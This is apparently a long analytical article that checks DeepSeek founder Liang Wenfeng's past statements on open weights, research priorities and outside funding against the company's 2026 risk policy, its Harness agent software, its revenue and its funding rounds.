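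Not all of this is money that DeepSeek would otherwise have earned. MWS Cloud processes every request inside Russia, which some customers will want and DeepSeek's own API does not offer. Some buyers in the United States similarly want to avoid sending their data to a Chinese company. Openness does not help with all of them, because an October 2026 order from the Department of Homeland Security restricted both the company and its models in federal civilian procurement. Brand and Lambert could not tell whether the order would apply to models that others had adapted from DeepSeek's or trained on their output.

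Releasing DeepInfer costs DeepSeek more. Brand and Lambert cite estimates that DeepSeek's gross margin on tokens is up to 90%, and they expect other hosts to adopt the software quickly. Those hosts can then cut their prices or keep the savings, and either way DeepSeek loses part of its cost advantage. If DeepSeek had been quietly preparing to stop releasing its models openly, it would have had an obvious reason to keep DeepInfer to itself, especially with a stock market listing a few months away.

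The listing might still make open models harder to justify. Public shareholders could reasonably ask why DeepSeek gives its main product to competitors, and Liang would need a better answer than "cultural behaviour". He seems to have already tried one on his private investors. ChinaTalk reports him arguing that a worthy mission does not reduce a good company's revenue and can strengthen its route to commercialisation. Closing the models might also do DeepSeek more harm than good, because people who are used to downloading them could switch to Alibaba's or Moonshot's.

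### What Liang told the investors

In the leaked transcript, Liang defends openness to investors. The most emphatic version appears in the Russian weekly *Argumenty i Fakty*, which drew on Russian retellings of the leak. In it, he calls open source an unshakeable principle and says that even the most powerful models are opened. He also reportedly said that ByteDance's model was closed and that he could see no benefit in it. The newspaper misdates the meeting to July 2026, when the transcript leaked. It took place in May. The newspaper's wording went through speech recognition and then translation into Russian, and it is much firmer than Reuters' account, which uses the word "likely".

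So "unshakeable" may well be a translator's word. In all the versions, he told investors he favoured keeping even the best models open. According to ChinaTalk, he seemed throughout the meeting to assume that future systems, including AGI, would be open. This is more convincing than his 2024 answer because he was asking the investors for money, and some of them might have preferred a closed model.

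### Permission from the ministry

DeepSeek may not always be free to decide whether its models stay open. In October 2026 China's Ministry of Commerce published a proposal that would require companies to get government approval before sharing frontier AI models and some other technologies internationally. It was not yet law. A rule on sharing models abroad would almost certainly cover DeepSeek, which publishes its weights on an American site.

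Brand and Lambert thought people had overreacted. Relying on an analyst's post on X, they read the document as setting up automatic approval for open-source technologies. They also passed on a suggestion that the ministry was more concerned with deals such as the sale of the Chinese start-up Manus to a Western company than with model releases. If they are right, the rule would add little more than paperwork to DeepSeek's releases.

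Those who took the proposal more seriously worried about what the ministry could do with the system later. Even a government that automatically approves every open release has a list of them and a procedure it can tighten. Liang did not say in 2024 what would happen if the state forbade publication. If it ever does, DeepSeek will have to break his promise as he worded it, though it would be unfair to blame him.

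### A new escape clause

On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of a risk policy that will govern which models it releases and how. Under the policy, it may withhold the weights of its most capable models. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) and ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) report that DeepSeek will approve a model separately for its own website and API and for publication as open weights, so a model that passes one review may still fail the other.

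For the weights, DeepSeek will compare each new model with the strongest open model and with the leading closed ones. It will do this in four areas where a model could cause serious harm, among them cyberattacks and biological weapons. The result in each area puts the model in one of three tiers:

- L1 models are weaker than the best open model. DeepSeek can publish them under its standard procedures.
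- L2 models match or beat the best open model but fall short of the best closed ones. DeepSeek must analyse how close they come to its "red lines", reduce the risks, test them without safeguards, consider a phased release and get the approval of an internal ethics committee.
- L3 models reach the level of the best closed ones. DeepSeek can publish their weights only if it has documented a sufficient safety margin below the red lines.

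Treating weights differently makes technical sense. A company that runs a model on its own servers can filter inputs and outputs, and it can change the filters when someone gets around them. Downloaded weights don't include those filters, so DeepSeek will test every candidate for open release without them.

Liu Xiaojie (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, reports DeepSeek's statement that it is still committed to open weights, which it believes help research, economic innovation, transparency and society's defences. The company's AI risk management policy does not close any particular model. *Argumenty i Fakty* overstates the change when it calls the policy the direct opposite of what Liang had told investors, but the newspaper is right that the promise to open even the strongest models is now conditional.

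The policy also makes the promise harder to check. DeepSeek will rely on expert judgement instead of fixed numerical limits, and it has not committed to publishing its full analysis of the safety margin for top-tier models. When it releases a model, it will state the risks it assessed and its reasons for publishing. If it withholds one, outsiders may have no way to tell whether it was worried about bioweapons or about competition from cloud providers such as DigitalOcean. Liu Xiaojie similarly observes that companies across the industry write their own safety commitments, and that it remains to be seen how strictly they will follow them when safety and profit conflict.

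Because the tiers are relative, they restrict DeepSeek most when it does well. If it falls behind Xiaomi and the other open labs, it can publish nearly everything. If it catches up with the closed American labs, which is roughly what a company pursuing AGI is trying to do, it has to justify each release. It might be able to publish a withheld model once other models have overtaken it, so in some cases the policy could mean a delay of months. Liang would then be keeping his promise for older models but not for the newest ones, which is more or less what Mistral was doing when Yu called it closed.

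Through early December 2026, DeepSeek has kept its 2024 promise to keep its models open, with R1-Lite-Preview and perhaps the speech models as minor exceptions. V4.1-Pro is likely to be the next serious test. DeepSeek said in September that the model was still to come, and it had not appeared in the change log by mid-November. If DeepSeek sells access to V4.1-Pro but withholds the weights, it will have broken its word even if it has a good safety reason, because Liang made no exception for safety.

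## Research rather than applications

Liang's statements about what DeepSeek would build are harder to check than his promise on openness because he qualified each one. In 2023 he told Yu that DeepSeek did not make applications, meaning finished products rather than the models they run on. By November 2026 it had a world-famous chatbot and an agent program with more than a million daily users.

### From "just research" to "nothing stops us"

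In the 2023 interview, Yu pointed out that many start-ups had stopped concentrating on foundation models, the general-purpose models on which others build, once the big companies entered the field. Liang replied that DeepSeek "won't prematurely focus on building applications". In his next answer he left out "prematurely" and said that DeepSeek did no "vertical integration or applications, but just research and exploration", in Cosmia Nebula's translation of Yu's interview. Judging by the questions around it, "vertical integration" here meant building models for a single industry, such as finance.

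The two answers make most sense together. The word "prematurely" implies that DeepSeek might well build applications one day, so the flat statement that followed describes its position in May 2023, although it sounds like a rule when quoted alone.

A year later Yu asked whether DeepSeek avoided applications because it lacked the skills to run them. Liang said that the technology was growing explosively but applications were not yet doing so. He said DeepSeek would not need to make its own products if the ecosystem he hoped for grew into a complete supply chain in which other companies built them. He added, in ChinaTalk's translation, that "if needed, nothing stops us from working on applications", though research and innovation would "always be our top priority".

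Because of that last sentence, Liang committed DeepSeek only to an order of priorities. Without it, he would have come close to committing the company to stay out of the product business. He did not say why applications might be needed, which could be for money, competition or the research itself. The word "always" applies to the ranking, so DeepSeek could release ten products and still rank research first.

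His reason was mostly about timing. In 2024 he said that using internet-era business logic to predict how AI would make money was like discussing General Electric and Coca-Cola when Pony Ma was starting Tencent. He made the same argument to investors in May 2026, telling them that discussing DeepSeek's product line at any point in the previous three years would have been a waste of time. Half a year earlier, he said, everyone would have proposed adding advertisements and shopping to the chatbot.

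Liang never ruled out making money, although Guiji Guancha attributed the phrase "no commercialization" to him. In 2026 he told investors that DeepSeek had always sold things but had never made selling its goal.

### What could test a priority

A ranking of research above applications is easiest to test when the two need the same people or machines and the company has to choose between them. Outsiders rarely see such a choice. They see DeepSeek's releases, which don't show what the company gave up to make them.

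DeepSeek does not publish staff numbers by team, but the leaked transcript contains a few hints. Liang says that a handful of people maintain the API, with no sales staff and no customer service. He also says that about half the company, including half of its core researchers, was labelling data, which means preparing the examples and graded answers from which a model learns. If the speech recognition got this right, it is a striking use of scarce researchers. Labelling is also hard to classify as research or applications, since the same data improve the model for science and for customers.

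DeepSeek's computing power also doesn't show whether it put research first. Liang gave the investors a total for its chips and said that most had arrived in the previous month or two, but he did not say how many went to experiments, training runs and customers. Even that breakdown might mislead. He told the investors that the next obstacle on the way to AGI was continual learning, the ability to go on learning from experience as a new employee does. He said that working on it took ideas and very few chips, and compared it to a lucky draw that anyone in the company could enter. A lab that thinks this way could use most of its chips to serve customers and still sincerely believe that research came first.

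### The chatbot

DeepSeek faced a visible choice between research and applications in January 2025, when its free assistant, an application by any normal definition, made the company famous within days. Lazarus (2025) wrote in *How DeepSeek's millennial cofounder went from lowkey math geek* on 29 January that Liang had been relatively unknown until the week before. Liang later told investors that none of this had been planned.

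A company that wanted to sell products would have spent heavily to keep those users. Liang said DeepSeek could have done that and fought ByteDance for them, perhaps aiming to become the next ByteDance or Tencent, but he chose not to. Alluding to a Chinese saying about people who pick up sesame seeds and lose the watermelon, he treated the consumer market of 2025 as the seeds and AGI as the watermelon. DeepSeek would pick up seeds in passing but wouldn't stop for them. It kept the app running as cheaply as it could because the users might be useful one day, though at the time they only cost money.

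ChinaTalk reports that the lab at one point considered "sunsetting" its consumer products. In the Chinese, Liang says 一度我们都不想维护那些用户了, roughly "at one point we didn't even want to keep looking after those users", and adds that the users could not be driven away. This is a little vaguer, since he may have meant closing the app or just neglecting it.

DeepSeek neglected its app to some extent. Liang told investors that the company had deliberately left many of its products unfinished. But it didn't abandon the app, which by November 2026 had speech recognition and speech synthesis that DeepSeek thought good enough to sell separately. Clubic's *DeepSeek : l'IA chinoise vise un chiffre d'affaires de 1 milliard* (2026) notes that the chatbot was still free in the autumn of 2026 and brought in no revenue.

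This is the best public evidence that Liang meant what he said in 2024. It is weaker than he made it sound, because DeepSeek had little computing power in 2025 and would have struggled to offer anything elaborate to hundreds of millions of people. But the company could probably have raised money for more chips, and it took no outside investment until 2026.

Liang's hope that others would build the products also came partly true. Because R1 was open, a company with far more traffic, such as Tencent, could offer it to its own users. People had asked Liang whether this would draw users away from DeepSeek's app, and he told the investors that he had seen no conflict in a year.

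### From a job advertisement to a desktop program

DeepSeek took a very different approach to agents, which are models that carry out a task in many steps using tools such as a web browser or a command line. *DeepSeek’s Harness team rushes to join the global AI agent race* (Chang, 2026) reports that Cui Tianyi, a quantitative trading expert formerly at Jane Street, joined DeepSeek in March 2026 to head a new Harness team.

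In May the senior researcher Chen Deli advertised jobs on the Beijing team building a coding agent with the working title "DeepSeek Code". The Decoder's *Deepseek wants to take on Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex* describes two of the positions, a developer and a product manager. DeepSeek wanted heavy users of rival tools such as Anthropic's Claude Code. The product manager would own the roadmap, analyse feedback and build a community of users, and both hires would work closely with the model researchers. These are ordinary duties at a software company, but Liang had told Yu in 2023 that DeepSeek did no such work. By June the team was so short of people that Cui said he was interviewing candidates every day.

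A harness is the software that turns a model into an agent. A language model on its own only produces text. To fix a bug, it has to request actions such as reading the project's files, changing some of them and running the tests to find out what failed. The harness carries out each request, gives the model the result and prompts it for the next step, repeating this until the task is done. It also controls how much of the earlier work the model sees at each step and keeps a record of everything. Chang compares the model to a brain and the harness to a nervous system.

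DeepSeek released its version, DeepSeek Harness, to developers on 13 August 2026, with the source code under the MIT licence. It has a small core called Cordis, which mainly loads and removes plugins and tracks the dependencies between them. Everything else is a plugin, including the model, the tools, the storage and the interface. Developers can replace any of these by editing a settings file, without changing DeepSeek's code.

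The preview had four modes:

- Standard mode was a full coding agent, able to edit files, search the web and hand parts of a job to other agents.
- Code mode let the model write one program that combined many tool calls, so that it did not have to stop after each one.
- Minimal mode had just a command line and a file editor. DeepSeek meant it for comparing models under simple, equal conditions.
- Creator mode was for building new plugins and new modes.

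The program also records everything the model sees in an append-only log, which developers can use to find out why a run went wrong or to retry from an earlier point. TechNode's *Against Claude Cowork, DeepSeek opens its open-source Harness to developers* (2026) cites DeepSeek's warning that updates might break compatibility. The headline compares Harness with Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, although the August version of Harness was a tool for programmers, started from the command line.

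The comparison fit better by 29 September, when DeepSeek published installers for Windows and macOS. Users could give the new version documents, spreadsheets or PDF files and ask for a data analysis, a chart or a presentation, according to IT Home's *DeepSeek Harness 桌面端预览版 v0.2 发布，支持插件安装与自动化任务*. They could also schedule recurring work, and DeepSeek's product page gives the example of a summary of the week's project notes every Friday at 5 p.m. The Chinese technology site 爱范儿 (ifanr), which tried the program for *DeepSeek Harness桌面版实测* (2026), noted that DeepSeek's introduction put everyday work first and treated programming as one use among several.

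On 31 October the Harness team released an open-source prototype called "Super-agent". According to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek drops enhanced coding agent with aim to rival Anthropic* (2026), it reads a development team's group chat, picks out complaints about the code and suggests fixes without being asked, whereas most agents wait for instructions.

DeepSeek counted about 271,000 daily users of the program in late September, just after the desktop release, and 1.54 million on 4 November, the Greek business paper Oikonomikos Tachydromos reported that month. Those users consumed about 92 trillion tokens a day, or 60 million each. For comparison, V4.1-Flash was the most used model on OpenRouter, a marketplace for many companies' models, in the last full week of September, with 19.6 trillion tokens that week.

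### A billion dollars a year

DeepSeek gives Harness away and earns its money on the API, as it does with its open models. Users sign in with an account on DeepSeek's developer platform, the same one businesses use for the API, and the program draws on the balance there. DeepSeek gave people who installed the desktop version 6 yuan of credit, valid until 6 October. Users can also connect models from other companies and pay DeepSeek nothing.

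By September 2026, DeepSeek's annualized revenue had reportedly reached $1 billion, up from less than $500 million a few months earlier. Annualized revenue assumes that recent revenue continues at the same pace for a full year. The Information's *DeepSeek’s Annualized Revenue Hits $1 Billion as Startup Finalizes $7.5 Billion Fundraising* attributed the $1 billion figure to two people with direct knowledge of the matter. DeepSeek did not comment when Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, asked about it.

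DeepSeek earned about 475 million yuan ($71 million) in the first seven months of 2026, roughly ten times its revenue for all of 2025, according to figures from The Information that Clubic repeats. That puts 2025 revenue at about $7 million. A run rate of $1 billion means about $83 million a month, so when it reached that rate DeepSeek was earning more in a month than it had in the first seven months of the year.

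The 2025 figure also corrects an older one. ChinaTalk writes that R1's API earned DeepSeek $562,027 on an average day in early 2025, which at that rate would come to about $200 million over the year. The daily figure came from DeepSeek's own theoretical calculation, and much of the traffic behind it was free.

Higher prices probably account for much of the jump in revenue. In mid-August DeepSeek raised prices for its latest flagship models by a factor of 2.3 to 4.5, according to Global Times' *What does DeepSeek's doubling annualized revenue mean for China's AI commercialization?* Tian Feng, a former research head at the AI company SenseTime, told the newspaper that the revenue showed customers were willing to pay more. Customers evidently stayed, but Global Times also calls growing demand the key, which doesn't follow. If every price had more than doubled, revenue would have too, even with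 no change in usage.

Very little of the billion can have come from Harness, because it had few users when the figure came out. Its share has probably grown since. If all 92 trillion daily tokens were charged at 0.3 US cents per million, V4.1-Flash's lowest rate at launch, they would bring in about $100 million a year. The true figure is probably higher, because new input and output cost more than text the model has already processed.

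In May Liang told investors that revenue of several hundred million dollars was quite possible in 2026. At a billion dollars in revenue, he said, DeepSeek's cash flow might turn positive and cover the cost of its research. He added that this was worth doing well but was not what people at the company really cared about.

### The fields Liang turned down

In the same meeting, Liang described his route to AGI as a staircase in which each step uses the ones before it. Chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model works through a problem in writing before it answers, was the step for 2025, and agents were the step for 2026. The later steps were continual learning, then AI that develops its own successors, and finally robots. He wanted robots last because by then the AI could do most of the design work.

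Liang also said that DeepSeek would not work on 3D or video generation. He recalled that after OpenAI presented its Sora video generator, companies large and small rushed to build their own, and the small ones later dropped theirs. He granted that video was a good business but said that DeepSeek would not enter a field for that reason alone. He also ruled out world models, which learn how physical surroundings change and respond to actions. ChinaTalk reports that he called these "irrelevant", but in the Chinese he says more mildly that they have little to do with the upper limit of intelligence at present and aren't the most important thing at this stage.

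These refusals are more informative than the general statement of priorities, because a DeepSeek video generator would be easy to notice. None of the company's main releases since the meeting has been one. DeepSeek may not have given up much by refusing, however. If small companies were abandoning video, it may have been a poor business for a lab of DeepSeek's size, whatever Liang thought of the market as a whole.

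Liang later treated multimodality, the handling of images and sound as well as text, as a component the product needed but not as part of the main line of research. In 2024 he had told Yu that it was one of three directions DeepSeek was betting on, along with natural language and the pair of mathematics and code. A lab's research plans should change over two years, and he had said at the time that even his own staff did not agree on a roadmap.

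### Product company or research lab

One explanation for Harness, which is a very effective way to sell API access, is that DeepSeek has become a product company. It took outside money for the first time in 2026 and plans to list its shares. At the May meeting, an investor asked Liang how he would balance pure research against the demands of public shareholders. Liang said he could have both, because selling API access could support a listed company even if the technology stopped improving.

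The Harness team has also adopted some of the methods DeepSeek turned down in 2025. It gives new users credit and plans an official plugin marketplace, with free tokens, technical help and promotion for plugin developers. In 2023 Liang said DeepSeek differed from the big companies in having no platform to promote. The marketplace will give it one, though a fairly open one.

In 2024 Liang ranked research first and thought applications could follow if needed. The September announcement is the evidence that fits this position least well, because part of the research it describes supports an application. According to IT Home, the team said DeepSeek would train its models to perform well in Harness and that its model research would support new features in the product.

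The other explanation, that agents were part of the research all along, has better support than a sceptic might expect. Liang told Yu in 2024 that mathematics and code were natural testing grounds for AGI, since a system can check its own answers and so teach itself. Two years later he told investors that a new DeepSeek model should first be useful to DeepSeek's own staff, because that would help them build the next model sooner. Leaving robots aside, he defined AGI as a system that could help develop the next version of itself. By that definition, a good coding agent is a direct step towards AGI, and selling it is a by-product.

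The dates fit this account too. Cui joined in March 2026, about three months before the first outside funding round closed, though the talks may have started earlier. The features of the August preview look like a research group's priorities. Minimal mode exists for testing models, and a complete log of every run would help a researcher find out why an agent failed.

This explanation calls for caution, because a company can describe almost any profitable product as a step towards AGI. Liang's list of refusals makes it somewhat more credible, as does his answer when an investor asked whether DeepSeek would follow Anthropic into products for finance, law and medicine. He said he hadn't thought it through, but that for now the sensible course in China was to put everything into general-purpose agents, starting with coding, and to give finance and medicine a lower priority. That matches what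 he told Yu in 2023 about staying out of single industries, and DeepSeek has not gone back on it.

The research explanation works well for the coding agent but less well for what followed. A tool that helps DeepSeek's researchers write code does not need to make slide presentations, and a marketplace for plugins would do little for continual learning. By the autumn DeepSeek was running a software product and competing for users, which it had declined to do with the chatbot. Probably a small share of its people worked on this, and the result doesn't look like a conventional product business. The code is free, other companies' models work in it, and about 60% of users have installed plugins that somebody else wrote. This use of plugins resembles the ecosystem Liang hoped for in 2024, except that he expected other companies to build the applications and DeepSeek built this one itself.

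Taken literally, DeepSeek has departed from its 2023 position that it did no applications, but it broke no promise, because "prematurely" and "if needed" both allowed for a change. Whether it has kept to the 2024 ranking is harder to judge. It did so with the chatbot and with video, where research and products conflicted. With Harness the two mostly align, so outsiders can't tell which has priority without seeing how the company divides its staff and chips. A prospectus for the planned listing might give figures for research spending and research staff, although DeepSeek would probably count the people who build Harness as researchers.

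## Doing without outside investors

In May 2023, when DeepSeek was a few weeks old, Liang was already talking to possible investors, without much success. When Yu asked how he could keep paying for foundation models, he replied that DeepSeek was also looking for different funders. He said many of the venture capitalists he had met had doubts about paying for research. They needed an exit, which means getting their money back by selling the stake or listing the company, and they wanted products on sale as soon as possible. A lab that put research first would find it hard to raise money from them.

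So he did not object to outside money in itself. In the previous answer he had called High-Flyer "one of our funders", which left open the possibility of others. Later in the interview he said that OpenAI's early backers had not been thinking about returns when they invested, and he would presumably have welcomed backers like that.

In 2024 Yu asked again whether Liang had a financing plan. She mentioned press reports of a DeepSeek listing and remarked that AI start-ups in Silicon Valley always ended up tying themselves to big companies. In ChinaTalk's translation he answered, "We do not have financing plans in the short term", and said that DeepSeek's problem was the ban on shipping advanced chips to China and had never been money. He did not mention a listing. When Yu suggested that AGI might need more publicity and richer allies, he said that more investment did not mean more innovation,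 since otherwise the big companies would already have all of it.

Liang's plan in the 2024 interview was to do without outside investors in "the short term", and he kept to it for longer than that phrase usually means. DeepSeek began its first outside fundraising in April 2026, 21 months after the interview.

### A rule without a source

Other people soon dropped the time limit. ChinaTalk wrote in the introduction to its translation that DeepSeek "has no plans to fundraise". In February 2025, Xinmin Weekly printed a quotation that it attributed to Liang: "Ask nobody, rely on no capital, just do it ourselves". The quotation goes on to say that money, once there is some, should finance new ventures. The magazine joins it to a remark from the 2024 interview that China needs people at the technical frontier. But the quotation is in neither Waves interview, and the magazine does not say where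 or when Liang said it, so it is weak evidence of his own words.

The Wall Street Journal published a more careful version the following month. Citing people familiar with the matter, it reported that Liang had told associates he was in no hurry to take investment because he feared outsiders' influence, especially that of investors linked to the government. Nover's *DeepSeek says no to outside investment* kept the words "for now" in its headline. Tech.co's *DeepSeek Is Avoiding Investors, Fears Outside Influence* was less careful, describing Liang as "particularly against government investors" although its subheading called him only cautious about them. In January 2026 a newsletter's *No Business Model* argued that lacking one was DeepSeek's "enduring advantage", but the company was looking for investors three months later.

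The full formula, "no financing, no listing, no commercialisation" (不融资、不上市、不商业化), seems to have spread only after that search became news. *DeepSeek's Reported US$7–10 Billion Funding Round* (2026), a newsletter article apparently written before the deal closed, says Liang's "three iron rules" had become an industry legend. TMTPost's *Seven Questions About DeepSeek's Over 50 Billion Yuan Financing Round* (2026), published on 16 June, says DeepSeek had "adhered to" the principles since its founding. In July, Guiji Guancha called the formula Liang's principle, and a commentator for the Hong Kong news site HK01 used the same words, without quotation marks, to describe how DeepSeek ran at the start.

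None of these writers says when or where Liang stated the rule. Somebody may have used the phrase before 2026, but Liang is not on record using it. All four wrote after the fundraising had begun, when saying he had broken a rule would have made a better story.

The formula may go back to Yu. Her introduction to the 2024 interview describes DeepSeek as the only one of China's seven large-model start-ups that had given up doing both models and applications, had not fully considered commercialisation and had not even raised capital. These were the interviewer's observations about the company that summer. Changing "has not" to "will not" and adding the stock market would produce something very close to the formula. This is a guess, but it would explain the formula without assuming a lost interview.

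Liang's statements also fit the formula badly. He told Yu in 2023 that publishing results could go together with commercialisation. The closest he came to a statement on listing is in the version of the leaked transcript that the Chinese business site Huxiu published. He says there that the first few dozen people did not start the company thinking about how much they would earn or about going public, and that anyone who had thought that way would not have joined. He was describing what they wanted in 2023, and his audience was about to buy shares.

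The verdict on the funding formula is therefore "never promised". Liang changed his plans in 2026, after a longer wait than he had suggested, but a reader who relies on the later accounts will think he broke his word.

### From $300 million to 51 billion yuan

The first reports, in mid-April 2026, described a small deal. CnTechPost's *DeepSeek reportedly launches first funding round at over $10 billion valuation* (2026) reported a valuation above $10 billion, and GMT Eight's *DeepSeek’s $10 Billion Valuation Financing Rumor And Four Layers Of Logical Judgment* (2026) put the amount at $300 million for about 3% of the shares. On 22 April The Information reported that Tencent and Alibaba were discussing a valuation above $20 billion. By 8 May DeepSeek hoped to raise up to 50 billion yuan, and Liang planned to invest the most himself. The round closed in mid-June at about 51 billion yuan ($7.4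 billion). In two months the amount had grown roughly 25-fold and the valuation fivefold.

According to Yicai, Liang put in about 20 billion yuan, Tencent 10 billion and the battery maker CATL 5 billion. The internet companies NetEase and JD.com and the investment firms Monolith and IDG Capital put in about 3 billion each, and two smaller firms 1.5 billion each. The National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund, which the Chinese government set up in 2025, put in about 980 million. These add up to 51 billion, which matches the total Yicai found in company records.

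Liang could find 20 billion yuan himself, so staff options were probably a large part of why he wanted outside investors. An option is a right to buy shares later at a price fixed now, so it pays only if the shares rise. If no outsider has ever bought shares, staff have little idea what their options are worth, and a rival offering cash or listed shares can more easily hire them away. GMT Eight saw the April proposal as a way to give the options a market price. Yicai reported that Liang told investors in May that a stable team was DeepSeek's one essential interest, and that the risk of losing it had fallen a good deal now that staff were getting options with the new round.

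Selling 3% of the company would have been enough to set a price for it, but would not have paid for much computing power. CnTechPost mentions a crash in late March that took DeepSeek's service down for nearly 12 hours, and the company's plan for its own data centre in a cold region, where cooling costs less. Liang told the investors that he was expanding very aggressively and would buy as many chips as he could at a reasonable price.

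The Information gave a more dramatic cause on 26 June, reporting that Anthropic's Mythos model had "spooked" DeepSeek into raising money. It dated the change to about two months earlier, which fits the April talks. A stronger rival would explain the hurry, and perhaps why $300 million stopped looking like enough. But this rests on one outlet's reporting, while Liang himself talked at length about staff and chips.

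Despite the options, DeepSeek lost some researchers to ByteDance, Xiaomi and other competitors, JRJ reported in September. DeepSeek had about 300 employees at the time and had just announced that it would hire 150 more.

### What the investors agreed to

DeepSeek has not confirmed the terms. Kong (2026) noted in *半年融资1500亿元，“技术理想主义者”梁文锋，被资本追着跑*, an article for the magazine China Entrepreneur, that the company's official WeChat account had posted only about models, open-source releases and technical reports since the news broke in April. The fullest account of the June deal is a Wall Street Journal report, reprinted by Mint, that cites people familiar with the deal.

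Most of DeepSeek's investors put their money into a limited partnership that bought shares in the company, rather than buying and voting shares themselves. In a limited partnership, the limited partners supply money and share in the gains but do not manage anything. A general partner makes the decisions, including how to vote any shares the partnership owns. Liang makes those decisions for this partnership. Tencent's 10 billion yuan, for example, bought it a claim on part of whatever the partnership's DeepSeek shares earn or sell for, but Liang votes the shares.

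Liang required investors, including Tencent, to hold their stakes for five years, so those who invested in June 2026 cannot sell until the middle of 2031. They also got no board seats, according to press reports that Huxiu collected.

The national AI fund was the exception. It bought its stake directly, for 980 million yuan (around $150 million). Huxiu states in the same passage that the fund was the only outsider with voting rights and that Liang holds 100% of the votes, which cannot both be true. The fund probably has ordinary votes, but its investment would have bought only about 0.3% of the company, too little to decide a vote.

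ET Net's *【ＡＩ】DeepSeek推進100億美元融資，梁文鋒承諾續開發開源AI模型* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report from May, in which sources said the fund was discussing an investment of about 10 billion yuan. The Journal reported that the fund had at one point planned to lead the round. It ended up investing about a tenth of the 10 billion yuan. Nobody has publicly explained who cut the investment. Liang was reportedly wary of government investors in 2025, so he seems the most likely person to have done it, although the fund may also have balked at his price, which rose quickly.

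### The second round

DeepSeek was seeking investment again within weeks. In mid-July it wanted to raise at least 10 billion yuan at a pre-money valuation of at least 480 billion, according to Fan and Li. The Information reported a fundraising target of 50 billion at the same time. Both may be right, since the 10 billion was a minimum.

Then the transcript leaked, and the deal nearly fell through when DeepSeek paused the round days before some investors expected to sign. HK01 reported speculation in China that investors had helped spread the transcript to build interest in the deal.

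The pause was short. A month later The Information described the round as going "full steam ahead", and by October the target had doubled to 100 billion yuan. DeepSeek could be selective about its investors. Mint reported that it turned away private funds that had raised their money from individuals. World Journal's *DeepSeek2輪融資新增31股東 新估值超6000億 再刷新中國AI業紀錄* says that investors got little information and almost no room to negotiate.

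In November the company registry recorded that a partnership called Hangzhou Chengyan, with 31 new partners, held 17.265% of DeepSeek. Liang was no longer a direct partner but still ran it through another firm, of which he owns 99%. His own stake in DeepSeek had fallen from 81.65% to 67.4%, according to Bloomberg's report in The Straits Times, *DeepSeek founder worth US$55 billion after latest fundraising* (2026). The Standard dated this fall to June, probably by misreading Bloomberg's sentence, in which June was the date of the higher figure.

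### Making the numbers agree

Accounts of the two rounds disagree about the sums, the valuations and Liang's share. The figures for registered capital, the nominal capital that a Chinese company records with the authorities, resolve most of the disagreement. Registered capital is tiny compared with the money investors pay, but ownership is proportional to it, so it works like a share count.

| Stage in 2026 | Registered capital (million yuan) | Liang's total stake |
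|---|---|---|
| Before Liang's own increase, reported in April | 10 | 84.29% |
| After that increase | 15 | About 89.5% (calculated) |
| After the June round | 16.4475 | 81.65% |
| After the second round | 19.9187 | 67.4% |

Liang himself added 5 million yuan of registered capital in the step reported in April, which would bring his holding to about 13.43 million. Dividing that by each later total gives 89.5%, 81.65% and 67.4%. The first matches the Journal's "nearly 90%" before the June deal, and the other two match the filings. So the 84.29% that Huxiu gave in July was out of date, and the fall to 67.4% came entirely from dilution, since Liang sold none of his holding and added nothing to it in the second round.

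Surprisingly, the June filings leave no room for new shares in return for Liang's 20 billion yuan. He may have paid that money for the April increase, at a far lower price than the outsiders paid in June, or invested it on other terms. Jiang (2026) reported in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* that leading the round would ensure that Liang still steered the company. His money helped by limiting how much of the company had to be sold to outsiders, who received only 8.8% although DeepSeek took in 51 billion yuan.

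If the outsiders paid 31 billion yuan for 8.8%, DeepSeek was worth about 352 billion yuan, or a little over $50 billion. That matches the Journal's figure and the top of the range Yicai calculated from disclosures by three listed companies that had invested indirectly. Jiang's source put the valuation at about 400 billion yuan, which is harder to reconcile with the filings.

Most of the differences between reports of the second round come from rounding. The Journal's sources gave $15 billion, Bloomberg "roughly 100 billion yuan", and World Journal, citing the company database Qichacha, 105.5 billion. The new shares came to 17.4% of the enlarged company. If they cost 105.5 billion, the company was worth about 605 billion yuan after the round, which fits the Journal's figure of $74 billion, or 500 billion yuan, before it. ET Net's *【ＡＩ】DeepSeek據報募資1055億元，最新估值或達6078億元* (2026) gives a similar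 valuation of 607.8 billion. World Journal's 615.5 billion looks slightly too high, and Bloomberg's $86 billion follows if the round was exactly 100 billion yuan.

Together the two rounds raised about 156 billion yuan in half a year. According to Bloomberg, they made Liang worth $55 billion on paper, more than any other founder of an AI model company.

### More money from the state

The national AI fund had supplied about 2% of the June money. In the second round, state-owned investors supplied more than a fifth, according to World Journal. The new partners included the telephone operators China Mobile and China Telecom. China Mobile's investment arm and an arm of Citic Securities, the state-owned bank preparing DeepSeek's listing, each took 7.65% of the partnership.

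Liang was reportedly most worried about government-linked investors in 2025, so taking their money is a considerable change, though his terms limit it. State investors hold more than a fifth of a 17.4% stake, or about 3.5% or more of DeepSeek, and nearly all of it is held through a partnership that Liang runs. Some state investors would not accept that structure and stayed out. Liang seems to have decided that he could take the state's money as long as it came without votes, but the state may not need votes to influence a Chinese AI company.

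His formal control looks secure. Chinese company law requires two-thirds of the votes for the biggest decisions, such as changing a company's articles or issuing new capital. Liang's own 67.4% is slightly above that threshold. With the Hangzhou Chengyan partnership's shares he has nearly 85%, not counting the partnership from June.

### Pressure to exit and to sell

Liang complained in 2023 that venture capitalists would want to exit and to see products quickly. The five-year lock-up stops investors from exiting while it lasts, and the partnership means nobody can outvote him on products.

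The terms also filter out some investors. One who had joined the negotiations told Yicai that DeepSeek was among the most capable labs in the world, but that his institution had not invested because DeepSeek had not told it enough about how it would make money or how investors could exit. Liang had heard both concerns in 2023, but by 2026 he could let investors who had them walk away.

The Journal reported in June that some investors, though they had no votes, had pushed DeepSeek to explore more ways to charge users. It mentioned this alongside the expansion of the agent teams, which might bring in revenue. Liang could refuse these investors, but he sought more funding a month later, and Tencent and CATL invested in both rounds. A company that expects to need more money has a reason to keep its investors happy.

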